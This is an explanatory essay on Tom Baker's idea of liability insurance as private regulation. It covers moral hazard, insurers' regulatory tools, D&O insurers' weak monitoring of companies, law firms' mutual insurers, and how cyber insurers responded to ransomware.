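# Tom Baker on insurance as governance and private regulation

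## How liability insurers come to regulate the people they insure

Insurance as governance is the idea that insurers, while pursuing their own business, shape the conduct of those they insure as a regulator would. Tom Baker, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, has developed the idea since the 1990s, partly by interviewing the lawyers and insurance professionals who handle claims. He and Kyle Logue of the University of Michigan were the two Reporters, or lead drafters, of the American Law Institute's restatement of the law of liability insurance (Priest, 2015, *A Principled Approach to Insurance Law*).

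Liability insurance pays for the policyholder's legal defence and for damages owed to others. In the United States it covers defendants in a very large share of injury lawsuits, and often determines whether anyone sues. One lawyer quoted in Baker's (2005) *Liability Insurance as Tort Regulation* looks first for a defendant who can pay, then for serious damages, and is confident he can prove fault if he finds both. Most individuals and small firms can pay only if they have a policy. Payments also rarely exceed the policy limit, which is the most an insurer will pay under a policy. In Texas in 2002, only 31 of 9,723 paid liability claims did. Baker (2010), in *Insurance in Sociolegal Research*, called liability insurers "the bankers for the tort system", which is the law under which injured people sue for compensation.

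As Abraham notes in *Liability Insurance and Accident Prevention*, an insured defendant is more likely to be able to pay the victim in full, but has less reason to worry about being liable in the first place.

### From moral hazard to control

The usual name for that cost is moral hazard, the tendency of people to take less care, or spend more on a loss, when an insurer pays. Economists made the term famous, but Baker (1996), in *On the Genealogy of Moral Hazard*, traced it to nineteenth-century fire insurance, when many people thought insurance itself was immoral and close to gambling. Fire insurers used "moral hazard" for a mixture of bad character and temptation. They did not deny that insurance could have harmful consequences, but claimed they could control them by turning away people of bad character and writing contracts that would not tempt honest customers to do wrong. In practice,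 Baker adds, judging character often meant stereotyping outsiders and minorities.

Economists took up the term "moral hazard" in the 1960s, beginning with Kenneth Arrow. They stopped considering people's character and wrote about incentives instead of temptation. In their models, people who bear less of a loss do less to avoid it, so insurance inevitably makes the losses it covers more frequent or more costly. By the 1990s newspaper columnists were concluding from this that cutting welfare and workers' compensation would reduce poverty and accidents at work.

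Baker objected that the models rest on assumptions that often fail. One is that money fully makes up for the loss, which is untrue of a broken spine. Another is that the insured person controls what causes the loss, though a driver doesn't design the car or the road. The models also leave out what insurers do besides collecting premiums and paying claims. Insurers require sprinklers and smoke alarms, and some pay a burglary claim only if the policyholder installs better locks.

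In the evidence he reviewed, Baker found no strong sign that insurance makes people less careful about bodily injury. One re-analysis found a small increase in accidents under no-fault car insurance, which frees drivers from much of their liability to others. Insurance more clearly affected what people spend after a loss, for example on doctor visits.

Liability is a harder case for Baker than injury. He acknowledges that a manufacturer loses only money in a lawsuit, and an insurer can replace money completely. So if liability insurance does not make firms careless, it must be mostly because of what insurers do to prevent carelessness.

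Baker's theory rests on the idea that taking on a liability gives an insurer a motive to control its customer's conduct. The insurer loses money on every claim, while the customer has less reason to be careful, a problem known as moral hazard. If insurers control conduct well, Baker wrote, the most important effect of moral hazard may be "not increased loss, but rather increased social control". He used health insurance as an example. Economists recommended that patients pay more of their own bills. Health maintenance organisations, which both insure patients and organise their treatment, instead lowered the price of a visit and controlled what doctors and patients could do. Baker compared them to a fire insurer that pays for every fire but manages arson so successfully that it can charge less than its rivals. His qualifications matter, because an insurer with a motive to control its customers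 might still lack the means.

Baker credited several earlier writers with the theme. The sociologist Carol Heimer had argued in 1985 that risk is "reactive", meaning that people's behaviour changes once they have insurance. When customers can influence a loss, she found, insurers often make them give up some control as a condition of cover, for example by accepting inspections or safety procedures. Pat O'Malley had described insurance adjusters enforcing household security, and Jonathan Simon had described universities reorganising campus life around the risk of liability. In the book they edited together, Baker and Simon follow the French social theorist François Ewald in treating insurance partly as a technology, a set of procedures for handling risk that an organisation can adopt without buying a policy.

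In the introduction to *Embracing Risk*, Baker and Simon (2002) observe that governments require car owners to carry liability insurance and employers to carry workers' compensation insurance, then mostly leave private companies to decide who qualifies. They call this delegated state power. The conditions and exclusions in a policy become a kind of private legislation that applies inside homes and businesses, where public officials have traditionally had less say. Heimer's chapter concerns home ownership. Lenders require homeowners' insurance before they grant a standard mortgage, and home insurers apply their own tests, so an insurer can keep someone from buying a house even after the bank has approved the loan. Baker's chapter, *Risk, Insurance and the Social Construction of Responsibility*, examines how insurers help make risks, and responsibility for them, collective.

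The addition fills a gap in the 1996 argument, because moral hazard gives an insurer a reason to control its customers but no power to do so. A customer who dislikes the conditions can try another insurer or, if no law or lender requires insurance, go without it.

Abraham (2013), in *Four Conceptions of Insurance*, sets the "governance conception" beside three others, which treat insurance as a contract, a regulated utility or a product. He warns that choosing a conception is no substitute for deciding what the law ought to do. If insurers act as a surrogate government, they can also abuse that position to benefit themselves, or to benefit a majority of policyholders at the expense of the rest.

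Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue were more enthusiastic. Their *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) proposed that insurance could substitute for some government regulation of safety. A condensed version from the Cato Institute, *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, says that insurers already "replace or augment" the work of public agencies. They argue that an insurer loses money when it misjudges a risk, whereas an agency that sets a poor standard does not pay for the accidents that follow. An insurer that discovers a cheap precaution can require it, lower the premium by more than the precaution costs, and take customers from its rivals. Insurers can also offer a choice where a regulator would issue an order. For example, owners who can fit sprinklers cheaply can do so in return for a discount, while others pay a higher premium. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship,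 saw in the article a kind of "law of conservation of regulation", under which insurance markets appear where liability has gone and government has yet to act. Ben-Shahar and Logue limit their claim to many situations, "though obviously not all", but Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz have since disputed even this limited claim.

### The seven tools

*Regulation by Liability Insurance* (Baker and Swedloff 2013) adopts much of this catalogue of methods but does not take up the bolder conclusion. It builds on Ben-Shahar and Logue, who had generalised an approach from Baker's earlier study of gun insurance with Thomas Farrish, and it lists seven tools. Almost all insurers use the first four to some degree. They offer loss prevention services less often, and only some use the last two.

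Risk-based pricing means charging higher premiums to policyholders who are expected to cost more in claims. This gives policyholders an incentive to avoid claims so that they pay less later. A discount for a precaution is also believable evidence that the precaution works, because the insurer has good reason to get its discounts right and can check them against its claims records. Baker and Swedloff think a person who already wants to avoid harming others might take more care with insurance than without it because of this evidence alone.

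An invented example shows how much depends on what the insurer can see. A firm has a 2% chance each year of a $10 million claim, and a safety measure costing $60,000 a year would halve that chance. The measure would cut the average cost of claims from $200,000 a year to $100,000, so it is worth having. Suppose the insurer covers the whole claim and charges the average cost of claims, adding nothing for expenses or profit.

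- If the insurer can see the measure and price it, the premium falls to $100,000. The firm spends $160,000 in all instead of $200,000, and gains $40,000 a year.
- If the insurer cannot see it, the premium stays at $200,000. A firm that takes the measure spends $260,000 and is $60,000 worse off, so it has no financial reason to bother.

Claims history will not help the second insurer soon, since the firm should expect a claim about once in fifty years without the measure and once in a hundred with it. An uninsured firm that could afford the $10 million loss would have bought the measure. A firm with only $3 million to lose would not, because halving the risk saves it $30,000 a year on average. For that firm, insurance with a well-informed price creates an incentive that liability alone does not. Baker and Swedloff make a similar point about ordinary drivers. Most have too little money to be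 worth suing, so without insurance the threat of a lawsuit hardly governs them.

Underwriting is deciding whom to insure, on what terms and at what price. Baker and Swedloff treat it separately from pricing because an insurer can ask about a precaution, or recommend one, without giving a discount for it. The insurer may not give one because checking that customers follow the advice would cost too much, or because it has too little data to estimate what the advice is worth. An applicant who wants to avoid claims can still act on the insurer's questions and suggestions, and the insurer can also refuse to sell a policy.

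Insurers use contract design to leave part of the loss with the policyholder. A deductible is the first part of a loss, which the policyholder pays before the insurer pays anything. A policy limit leaves the policyholder with any loss above a set amount, and coinsurance leaves them with a share of the whole loss. An exclusion removes a kind of loss or claim from coverage, most commonly harm that the policyholder intended. These terms are meant to keep policyholders careful, but their effect depends heavily on the amounts. In the invented example, with a $1 million deductible, the $60,000 measure would save the firm only $10,000 a year of its own money. The deductible would have to reach $6 million before the measure paid for itself. Limits can have even less effect. Baker and Swedloff doubt that they make drivers more careful, because victims so rarely collect anything above the limit.

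After an accident, insurers use claims management, which is control over how a claim is investigated, defended and settled. It addresses the second half of moral hazard, the policyholder's indifference to the cost of a claim once someone else is paying. Under consumer and small-business policies, the insurer usually runs the defence and decides whether to settle. Larger organisations often direct their own defence, with the insurer keeping a say. The insurer also learns from each claim what goes wrong and how, and can use that knowledge to set prices and give advice.

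Loss prevention services are the most recognisable form of regulation on the list. They include advice, inspection and requirements meant to stop insured losses from happening. Many others sell such advice, but Baker and Swedloff argue that the insurer's is distinctive because it is "bonded". If a client follows an accountant's or a consultant's advice and suffers a loss anyway, the client must prove that the adviser was negligent and that the negligence caused the loss. An insurer pays for the loss whether its advice was good or bad, so it has a stake in being right and customers have a reason to listen.

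An insurer backs its advice with its own money only as far as its coverage extends. It has no money at risk for losses that exceed the policy limit or that the policy excludes. It also has none at risk when it sells advice without coverage, as CRICO, the insurer of Harvard's affiliated hospitals, does to hospitals it does not insure.

Research and education are harder to explain as self-interest, because an insurer that pays for a safety study also helps its competitors and their customers. Baker and Swedloff suggest that insurers may want a better-known brand or goodwill from their own regulators, or may hope to attract careful customers, who tend to be cheap to insure. Insurers also engage with public regulators. When an industry is convinced enough of a precaution's value, its leaders may ask government to require it, which also makes government responsible for enforcing it. Personal motives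 can also play a part. According to Mothers Against Drunk Driving, two of its first major donors were insurance executives who had lost relatives to drunk drivers.

### Cars and guns

Baker and Swedloff compared how insurers use these tools in several fields, and car accidents and gun violence came out furthest apart.

Nearly every American driver who is worth suing has liability insurance, because car lenders and state laws require it. Insurers set premiums using large amounts of data, including the type of car, the miles driven and the driver's accident record. They also fully control the defence and settlement of claims. Yet Baker and Swedloff found no insurer giving tailored safety advice to individual drivers, whose premiums are too small to pay for it. The policies also do little to reduce moral hazard. They may not need to, because drivers may well die in a serious crash they cause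 and so already have a reason to be careful.

The industry acts collectively instead. As the Cato Institute article describes, car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests new models and publishes ratings that are often stricter than the government's. They have also lobbied for compulsory safety devices such as airbags. Car insurers put more effort into governing the car than the driver. Baker and Swedloff expected insurers' prices to have a real effect on accidents but found few econometric studies of it, so the number of accidents prevented is less certain.

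Liability insurers use almost none of their regulatory tools on gun violence. Many of the people who commit it have no homeowners' policy, and the policies that exist exclude intentional injury. Many policies now also exclude harm from criminal acts, even when the injury was an accident. Home insurers ask applicants about guns, but only to learn whether a valuable gun needs extra cover against theft. Underwriters do take an interest in safety at businesses such as gun clubs, where accidents to members and guests are insured losses.

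The exclusion affects what plaintiffs' lawyers allege and whether they sue. In Baker's interviews, they explained that they avoid alleging a deliberate assault, because no insurer will pay for one, and look for negligence to allege instead. After the Columbine school shooting, the victims' families sued the gunmen's parents and reached a $1.6 million settlement, which the parents' homeowners' insurers paid. When lawyers can't find negligence to allege, they usually don't sue. Insurers then have no losses to prevent and little reason to fund research or lobby, especially on guns, where one company had already drawn bad publicity for seeming "anti-gun". Baker and Swedloff call the use of such contract terms "deregulation by exclusion" in their comparison table.

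Guns are a hard case for the idea that regulation is conserved. There is little civil liability for gun violence in practice, and no insurance market has developed to take its place. Health insurers pay to treat gunshot wounds, but Ben-Shahar and Logue themselves think health insurers are poorly suited to regulating dangerous products, because they don't track what their policyholders buy or how they use it. Guns are an imperfect test, though, because governments do regulate them to some extent. Medical malpractice insurance falls between the two extremes. Some insurers offer safety training, but their lobbying has mostly aimed to limit doctors' liability, which also reduces claims but does nothing for patients.

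That last case shows why Baker and Swedloff are careful about what they claim. An insurer wants to pay out less, and preventing harm is only one way to do that. They call their framework "admittedly thin" and use moral hazard as a "narrative device" for comparing kinds of insurance, without assuming it explains everything insurers do. They also say that many entries in their table lack good documentation. They offered the seven tools as a guide to what researchers should ask insurers and their customers, which leaves open whether insurers regulate well, or in some fields at all. In 2013 it was already unclear why insurers of company directors hardly used the tools while some insurers of law firms seemed to use most of them.

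## Company directors and large law firms: weak and strong control by insurers

Almost every public company in the United States buys directors' and officers' (D&O) liability insurance, which covers the company and its managers, chiefly against shareholder lawsuits. In the mid-2000s, Baker and Fordham University's Sean Griffith studied whether D&O insurers govern companies as economic theory predicts. They reported the results in articles and then in a book, *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010).

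In the typical lawsuit, investors allege that a company released false information that inflated its share price, and that they bought at that price and lost money when the truth came out. At the time, about 2% of public companies faced a shareholder class action each year. The median settlement in 2005 was $7 million, though a few huge ones raised the average above $24 million. Insurance covered nearly all settlements in full.

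*The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* (Baker and Griffith 2007) gives three theoretical reasons to expect the insurer to monitor the company. First, monitoring is a way to manage moral hazard. Second, it would give shareholders a benefit in return for the premiums. Investors who own shares in many companies have already spread the risk of a lawsuit against any one of them, so they have little need for insurance against that risk. Third, an insurer backs its advice with its own money.

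For *Predicting Corporate Governance Risk* (2007), Baker and Griffith interviewed 41 people between late 2004 and early 2006. Twenty-one were underwriters, from 14 companies. The rest were actuaries, brokers, lawyers, claims specialists and the corporate risk managers who buy the policies. Leaders of a trade association provided the first names, and those people suggested others, so the sample was not random. But two insurers, AIG and Chubb, collected more than half the premiums, so a few dozen people could describe much of the market. The timing is a bigger worry, because prices had risen sharply in 2001–2003 and underwriters were still unusually strict when they were interviewed.

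### Many questions before the sale, few afterwards

Underwriters investigated companies closely before selling them a policy. They studied the accounts, met senior managers under confidentiality agreements and sometimes hired forensic accountants. One insurer kept a database of directors whom shareholders had sued. The underwriters said that "culture" and "character" mattered most. By this they meant whether pay and weak controls tempted staff to misstate results, and whether managers thought the rules applied to them. One underwriter asked a finance chief whether his company had ever polluted an aquifer. The man replied, "It was a small aquifer," and the underwriter judged him a bad risk.

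Insurers were much looser in turning these judgements into a price. They started from a formula based on factors such as the company's market value, industry and share volatility. Underwriters then raised or lowered the price at their discretion, by up to 40% according to one broker. Some allowed up to 15% for a score from a governance rating firm, and a few had set adjustments for particular governance features. The insurers' own actuaries doubted that underwriters applied any of this consistently. A broker said that one insurer would give a troublesome client "a really good deal" at the end of a month if the insurer was short of its sales target. So a company considering tighter controls could hardly work out what it would save, whereas a building owner can be told the discount for sprinklers.

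Baker and Griffith also doubted that the price differences were large enough to change anyone's behaviour. On a hypothetical premium of $2 million, a 15% surcharge is $300,000, which is very little for a company worth billions. Settlements make the problem worse, because if plaintiffs settle for whatever insurance is available, a very harmful fraud costs the insurer little more than a moderate one. Premiums based on those costs are then similar too, and well-run companies subsidise badly run ones.

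Baker and Griffith found that insurers did not monitor a company's governance once its policy was in force. Insurers also did not require reforms as a condition of cover or provide loss prevention services. Policies commonly lapsed within sixty days of a large acquisition unless the company and the insurer renegotiated. The insurer could then charge for the new risk, but it did not tell the company how to run itself.

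The company also chose its own lawyers and ran its own defence, and the insurer reimbursed the cost. Lawyers and claims managers at one industry conference agreed that defence costs came to at least 25% of a typical class-action settlement. One claims manager said 50% or even 100% was increasingly common.

### How settlement avoids the fraud exclusion

D&O policies exclude actual fraud, which should leave dishonest managers to pay out of their own pockets. The exclusion's effect depends on its wording. Insurers want it to apply when fraud has "in fact" occurred, while policyholders push for "final adjudication", which requires a court's final finding of fraud. Under that wording, a settlement preserves cover because the case ends before a court can make the finding. Griffith, in *D&O Insurance and the Ability of Shareholder Litigation to Deter*, adds that plaintiffs can allege recklessness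 instead of deliberate fraud, much as lawyers in shooting cases look for negligence to allege.

In a hypothetical case that leaves out defence costs, shareholders sue a company and its managers. The company has a $5 million deductible and $75 million of cover above it. A final finding of fraud would remove cover for every defendant.

| Outcome | Insurers pay | Company and managers pay |
|---|---|---|
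| $60 million settlement | $55 million | $5 million |
| $300 million in damages, no final finding of fraud | $75 million | $225 million |
| $300 million in damages, final finding of fraud | Nothing | $300 million |

In the settlement, the company pays the $5 million and the managers pay nothing. After a trial, the company would normally pay most of the damages if it could. The managers would face a real risk of paying personally if the company went bankrupt or the law stopped it from reimbursing them. Such personal payments are very rare. Research that Baker and Griffith cite found only one case since 1980 in which outside directors had paid personally after a trial.

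Now suppose the shareholders have a one-in-five chance of winning the $300 million. If the insurers' liability stopped at the policy limit, a trial would cost them at most $15 million on average, so they would do better to fight than to pay $55 million. But an insurer that turns down a reasonable settlement within the policy limit risks a ruling that it acted in "bad faith", which can make it liable for the whole judgment. If the insurers expected such a ruling, they would face a one-in-five chance of paying $295 million, or $59 million on average, and settling would be cheaper.

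The managers want to settle too, since it costs them nothing, and the plaintiffs' lawyers would rather collect from an insurer than from individuals. In *How the Merits Matter*, Baker and Griffith (2009) describe the two sides as colluding to press the insurer into settling, on terms that may not reflect the strength of the case. Because so few cases go to trial, the parties have only earlier settlements to go by, which were shaped by the same pressures.

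Insurers have some leverage. An insurer with grounds to dispute a claim can get the policyholder to contribute to the settlement, which Griffith describes as "cashing in" its coverage defences. An insurer can also threaten to cancel a policy because the company lied in its application. This threat is weak, because insurers have to keep their customers, and one lawyer told Baker and Griffith that insurers had tried this against the former heads of Tyco and HealthSouth and failed.

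### Why don't these insurers monitor?

Baker and Griffith partly blame the managers' self-interest. Managers choose the insurance but shareholders pay for it, so managers have no reason to choose an insurer that asks difficult questions throughout the year. The contents of the policy give this explanation some support. Companies usually say that they need D&O insurance to recruit good directors, but only one of the policy's three parts protects managers whom the company cannot reimburse. The other two protect the company's own finances, which is of little use to shareholders with diversified holdings.

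An industry reply in Insurance Journal (2007) accepted the main findings but disputed the explanation. Its writer argued that competition prevents insurers from making demands, because an insurer that does so loses the sale if ten rivals will give the same discount without them. The writer added that good governance advice is expensive to provide, many companies distrust their insurers, and the benefits are uncertain because a company "can do everything right and still get sued". Managers also fear prosecutors and a ruined reputation whether or not they have insurance, according to the reply.

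The explanations based on competition and self-interest are more compatible than this exchange suggests. Competition explains why no insurer is the first to monitor, and managers' self-interest would explain why customers dislike being monitored. The objection that monitoring has uncertain benefits is more independent of the other two. An insurer can't require a company to have a less arrogant chief executive, but it could require better controls over when sales count as revenue, which underwriters told Baker and Griffith mattered a great deal.

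Miazad, in *D&O Insurers as Climate Governance Monitors*, collects further reasons from the literature for weak monitoring by D&O insurers. Law firms already give boards tailored advice that attorney-client privilege keeps confidential, and an insurer would struggle to compete with that. Shareholders also want companies to take business risks, and they may be paying for insurance to give directors some freedom from the fear of lawsuits. If so, weak monitoring is partly deliberate.

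The D&O Diary's *A Critique of Requiring Mandatory D&O Insurer Rotation* (2020) disputed a different account, in which Andrew Verstein of UCLA argued that insurers and their customers are too comfortable with each other.

Verstein set it out in full in *Changing Guards* (2022). An "active" insurer tries to find out how risky a customer is and prices accordingly. A "passive" one pays the claim and recovers the money through higher premiums in later years, so it can ignore bad governance as long as the customer stays. About 93% to 96% of companies kept their D&O insurer each year from 2013 to 2018.

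Those renewal rates fit Verstein's account, but they would look the same if insurers matched each other's prices and policyholders had no reason to switch. His theory also requires a market with little competition, whereas Baker and Griffith described a fluid one that new insurers could easily enter. Premiums after a claim would provide a sharper test. An active insurer should raise them only as far as the claim reveals future risk, while a passive one should raise them even after a fluke. Verstein draws that distinction, but he also says that the two are hard to tell apart in practice.

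### Disclosure, rotation and climate risk

The book's final chapter is about making shareholder lawsuits a better deterrent. In their work on settlements, Baker and Griffith argue that the best remedy would be for courts to decide more cases. Failing that, they want companies to disclose their D&O insurance and the terms of their settlements. Griffith's list of what to disclose includes premiums, limits, the structure of the cover, and who paid what share of the defence and the settlement.

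Disclosure is meant to work through the share price. If an insurer charges a company more than it charges similar companies, investors could take that as a warning about the company's managers and pay less for its shares. Investors would have to allow for size, industry and policy terms, and compare only policies sold at about the same time, because premiums rise and fall across the whole market.

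This remedy works only if premiums carry information about governance, and readers of the book disagree about whether they do. In 2013 the journal *Law & Social Inquiry* published commentaries on the book by Carol Heimer and Jodi Short. The journal's *Introduction* (2013) placed the book between the view that shareholder lawsuits are a useful deterrent and the view that they are opportunism by plaintiffs. One of the commentaries, *Failed Governance* (2013), takes the book to show that premiums do not vary with risk. The 2007 article was less bleak, since it described underwriters as at least trying to price risk. If *Failed Governance* is right, investors would learn little from published premiums. The essay also argues that governments and insurers share the work of governing companies, so insurers' neglect of their part is a failure of governance as well as a poor business decision.

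Verstein would instead force companies to change insurers at least every five years. An insurer that knew it would soon lose the customer could not count on recovering its losses later, and would have to examine and monitor the company from the start. He compares this to the rule that audit partners must rotate every five years. The drawback is that each new insurer would know less about the company than the one it replaced.

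By 2024 there were some signs of change without either reform. Miazad interviewed insurance experts and found D&O insurers beginning to ask how boards handle climate risk. She argues that climate change gives insurers a stronger motive than ordinary misconduct does, because it exposes them both to claims on many kinds of policy and to losses on their own investments. In one programme, linked to the broker Marsh, law firms help insurers assess companies' environmental and social risks, which could ease the shortage of expertise.

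Miazad calls these practices nascent, and much of what she describes happens while insurers are deciding whether to sell a policy. Baker and Griffith found that insurers asked many questions at that stage too, but a broker they interviewed said that the new interest in governance after Enron was already fading. The harder test is whether insurers keep monitoring companies after the sale and still ask about climate when competition for customers is fierce.

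### Law firms that own their insurer

Large law firms accept far more control from their insurers. They could buy malpractice insurance from commercial insurers that ask little of them, yet nearly half the firms in the AmLaw 100 and 200, two rankings of large American law firms, belong to mutual insurers, which are owned by their policyholders rather than by outside investors. For *Mutually Assured Protection Among Large U.S. Law Firms* (2017), Baker and Swedloff talked to dozens of people in law firms and the insurance industry, including some at the notoriously secretive mutuals, to find out why firms join.

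A law firm that belongs to a mutual insurer must contribute capital and some of its partners' time, and it pays a lot for membership. It must also give the mutual, whose other owners compete with it for clients, information about its governance, balance sheet, risk management, strategic plans and malpractice liability. These demands are conditions of membership, so the mutuals do not control their members through price alone.

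Part of the explanation is that mutuals deal with familiar problems in insurance. One is adverse selection, the tendency of the riskiest customers to be the keenest buyers. A mutual that sees a firm's internal records can judge its risk better than an insurer that relies on an application form. Another is moral hazard, the tendency of insured firms to take less care. In a mutual, each member has its own capital at stake if the others are careless. Mutuals also help with long-term contracting, because a firm that part-owns its insurer has less reason to fear that the insurer will drop it when market conditions worsen.

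Baker and Swedloff add their own explanation, which is that lawyers want autonomy. Many lawyers believe that a mutual insurer protects their professional independence. Liability and insurance will impose some control on them anyway, and they prefer that other lawyers exercise it. If Baker and Griffith are right, directors also want independence, but they get it by choosing an insurer that leaves them alone.

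Swedloff gave a further reason in Temple Law School's *How Law Firms Purchase Malpractice Insurance*. Large firms often ask for advice on avoiding claims before any insurer urges them to take it. The trade press reports malpractice suits, and a firm can lose clients over a suit even when insurance pays the damages. Firms also want to know whether they have more claims than their rivals, and why. Partners, unlike the directors of a large company, may have much of their own wealth in the firm. Good advice therefore helps insurers and brokers win customers as well as reduce claims.

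Mutuals rely on stock insurers for reinsurance, which is insurance that an insurer buys for itself, and for excess cover, which pays once the first layer of insurance runs out. Stock insurers can spread very large losses much more widely than a group of law firms could. In return, the mutuals help their members get that cover. Baker and Swedloff also found that mutuals improve how stock insurers behave, which benefits lawyers at firms that never joined a mutual.

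The contrast with company directors fits the self-interest explanation well. Law partners own the business that a claim would damage, while a company's managers mostly spend shareholders' money. But the two cases differ in other ways that could produce the same result. Large law firms do similar work, so one firm can learn from another's mistakes, whereas D&O insurers cover companies as different as drug makers and motorcycle manufacturers. Law firms also choose to join a mutual insurer, and those willing to share their records may already have been more careful.

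Verstein blames long relationships for making D&O insurers passive, but such relationships are also part of what attracts law firms to mutuals, so they can't fully explain either case. Forced rotation would end the kind of long relationship that the mutuals depend on.

If law firms also seek advice from commercial insurers and brokers, as Swedloff's account suggests, then the partners' stake in their own firm may matter more than their stake in the insurer. The comparison between mutual and commercial insurers is imperfect because the mutuals influence what commercial insurers do. The interviews also don't establish that members of the mutuals commit less malpractice. Testing that would require comparing claims at member firms with claims at similar firms that have commercial insurance, preferably including firms that had switched from one to the other.

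## Ransomware: how insurers handled a new technological risk

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays for the key. It is harder for insurers to deal with than careless directors or lawyers, because criminals cause the losses, and they have signed no policy and can change their methods whenever insurers change theirs. Baker and Anja Shortland, a political economist at King's College London, studied how insurers coped. Between late 2019 and mid-2022 they interviewed 25 senior people in insurance, law, security and policy in Europe and the United States, and checked what they heard against the trade press.

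Baker and Shortland proposed a revised theory, in which insurers govern to help business continue and safety is a by-product. Earlier researchers had mostly looked for insurers who tell people what to do, as when a home insurer insists on a burglar alarm. But neither buyers nor sellers of insurance want safety for its own sake. A company that took every possible precaution would get little work done, and an insurer that demanded every precaution would have few customers. Their oldest example is an English statute of 1601, which set up a tribunal to settle marine insurance disputes quickly. This helped merchants return to trading sooner, though it did not prevent shipwrecks.

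In May 2021 hackers entered Colonial Pipeline's network using the password to a dormant employee account. The company shut down its pipeline, petrol ran short along the American east coast, and the chief executive paid a ransom of $4.4 million in Bitcoin. Colonial had a $15 million cyber policy to cover the ransom. The policy worked as a way to keep the business running, but it failed as a means of security. The insurers had not got Colonial to prevent the break-in, and the payment probably encouraged other attackers.

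### From inspections to emergency response

Cyber insurance dates from the mid to late 1990s. Some underwriters and brokers worried about businesses that had begun publishing online, while others worried about faulty software or stolen credit card numbers. Underwriters at Lloyd's of London who already insured against kidnapping added cover for extortion by hackers. In the United States, these products merged into one that dealt mainly with liability for stolen customer data.

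Some early insurers assessed an applicant's security before selling a policy, as the theory predicts. The assessments were expensive, customers resented the intrusion, and insurers could not show that their results improved. In annual market surveys from 2001 to 2004, the number of insurers requiring assessments rose and then quickly fell. As with directors' insurance, customers who disliked one insurer's demands could go to another that made none, and brokers knew which insurers those were.

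Cyber insurance was profitable without much prevention, and insurers also had cheaper ways to protect themselves. They sold narrow cover with low limits, one year at a time, so they could raise prices or change the terms before losses grew too large.

Customers did want help after hackers broke into their systems. Insurers assembled panels of approved lawyers, technicians and public relations advisers, bought their services in bulk and quickly connected victims to them. When ransomware became common, insurers added specialists who could restore files, negotiate with hackers and pay them in cryptocurrency.

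Insurers cared more about recovery than about the ransom because recovery could cost far more. In 2016 the Lansing Board of Water and Light, a public utility in Michigan, paid a $25,000 ransom, but response and recovery ended up costing $2.4 million. Cutting that cost by a tenth would have saved nearly ten times as much as negotiating the ransom down to zero. So insurers paid ransoms when paying was the cheapest way to get a client working again.

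From about 2016, developers supplied ransomware to "affiliates", who broke into networks and shared the proceeds. At first the gangs demanded a few hundred dollars, and the decryption keys they gave victims who paid often failed. Response firms began telling each other which gangs supplied working keys, and this gave gangs a reason to supply them. The gangs then started researching what each victim could afford, sometimes finding its insurance certificate on its network, and some demands rose into the millions.

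As more companies kept good backups, gangs began using "double extortion" in 2019. They copied sensitive data before locking it and threatened to publish it, so a victim that could restore its files still had a reason to pay. A quick, private payment could spare the insurer the cost of privacy lawsuits, but it also made further attacks more attractive to gangs.

### Kidnappers and hackers

Siegelman and Parchomovsky (2020), in *Moral Hazard Due to Parties Other Than Insureds*, call this problem third-party moral hazard, meaning losses that uninsured people create because someone else has insurance. A deductible does little to reduce them, because the person whose behaviour changes is not the policyholder.

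Competition makes the problem worse because an insurer that refuses to pay a ransom shares the benefit with its competitors. Suppose that refusing to pay one gang costs an insurer $200,000 more than paying, but discourages later attacks that would have cost all insurers together $1 million. An insurer with a tenth of the market would save only $100,000 from those avoided attacks, so it pays the ransom, although insurers as a group would have been $800,000 better off if it had refused.

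How strongly hackers respond to insurance is uncertain. Mott, Turner and colleagues (2023), in *Between a rock and a hard(ening) place*, cite a member of the REvil gang who called insured organisations "one of the tastiest morsels", but they treat such remarks as anecdotal. They also cite a survey in which 89% of recent ransomware victims had cyber insurance, compared with 70% of organisations that had not been attacked. Some victims, however, may have bought their policies after the attack.

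Kidnap insurers at Lloyd's had faced a similar problem and largely contained it. From the late 1970s they gave clients detailed security advice, kept the insurance secret and sent professional negotiators when someone was kidnapped. The negotiators bargained patiently, so most kidnappers made little or no profit after the cost of guarding hostages and keeping them alive. According to *Insurance as Crime Governance*, published by the British security think tank RUSI, kidnap insurers also made sure that firms in their market did not compete on terms that would undermine these practices. Cyber insurers had built no comparable institutions and had not agreed on how best to negotiate.

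The Lloyd's method lost to the American one because it cost clients more. While hackers were asking for a few thousand dollars, haggling was hardly worth keeping a business closed and risking a privacy lawsuit. Chubb, a leading kidnap insurer, included extortion in its ordinary cyber policy in 2009 and stopped requiring separate kidnap cover for it.

The method might not have worked against ransomware anyway. Holding a hostage is expensive and dangerous for a kidnapper, but stolen data costs almost nothing to keep, and a gang can sell a copy after the victim pays. The kidnap and ransomware specialists at RUSI's workshop agreed that kidnap protocols could not serve as a blueprint. *Cyber Insurance and the Ransomware Challenge* (MacColl et al.) still calls for more discipline across the market so that fewer victims pay, but it does not recommend banning ransom payments.

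### Why insurers learn little from claims

In *Lessons Lost*, Woods, Böhme and colleagues (2023) interviewed 69 lawyers, technical investigators, insurers and others. They found that lawyers' efforts to keep investigations secret often prevent insurers from using claims to learn which precautions work.

A company that discovers an attack calls its insurer's hotline, which is typically run by a law firm. A lawyer then often hires the investigators for the company, hoping that attorney-client privilege will keep their findings out of court. A written list of what the company should have done would help anyone suing it, so most of the lawyers discouraged formal reports or preferred oral recommendations. In one case a lawyer and an investigator argued at length over whether a report could include the words "the server was vulnerable".

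One of the largest American cyber insurers sees a forensic report in fewer than 5% of claims. Most insurers accept this secrecy because it can reduce the damages they pay. A minority of underwriters objected strongly that it kept them from learning which security measures worked. Baker and Swedloff trusted insurers' discounts because insurers could check them against claims, but a cyber insurer that never learns how the hackers got in can't do this.

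Woods and colleagues do not conclude that lawyers make incident response worse overall. A small firm with no plan for an attack gains a lot from a hotline and a team that has already agreed its fees. They suggest that insurers could at least ask for reports on minor incidents, which seldom lead to lawsuits. Two of Woods's co-authors, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, have since used the record of cyber insurance to predict how well insurance will regulate AI.

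### Stricter demands and falling prices

Insurers became more demanding once ransomware cost them enough. Mott and colleagues held interviews and a workshop with 96 professionals who had experience of the British market, and found that ransomware had been a key cause of a "hard" market, in which cover is scarce and insurers can dictate terms. Insurers raised their minimum standards, particularly for secure backups and for multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The researchers took this as evidence that cyber insurance can work as governance. But some organisations could no longer get suitable cover, and a few industries had trouble getting it however good their security was.

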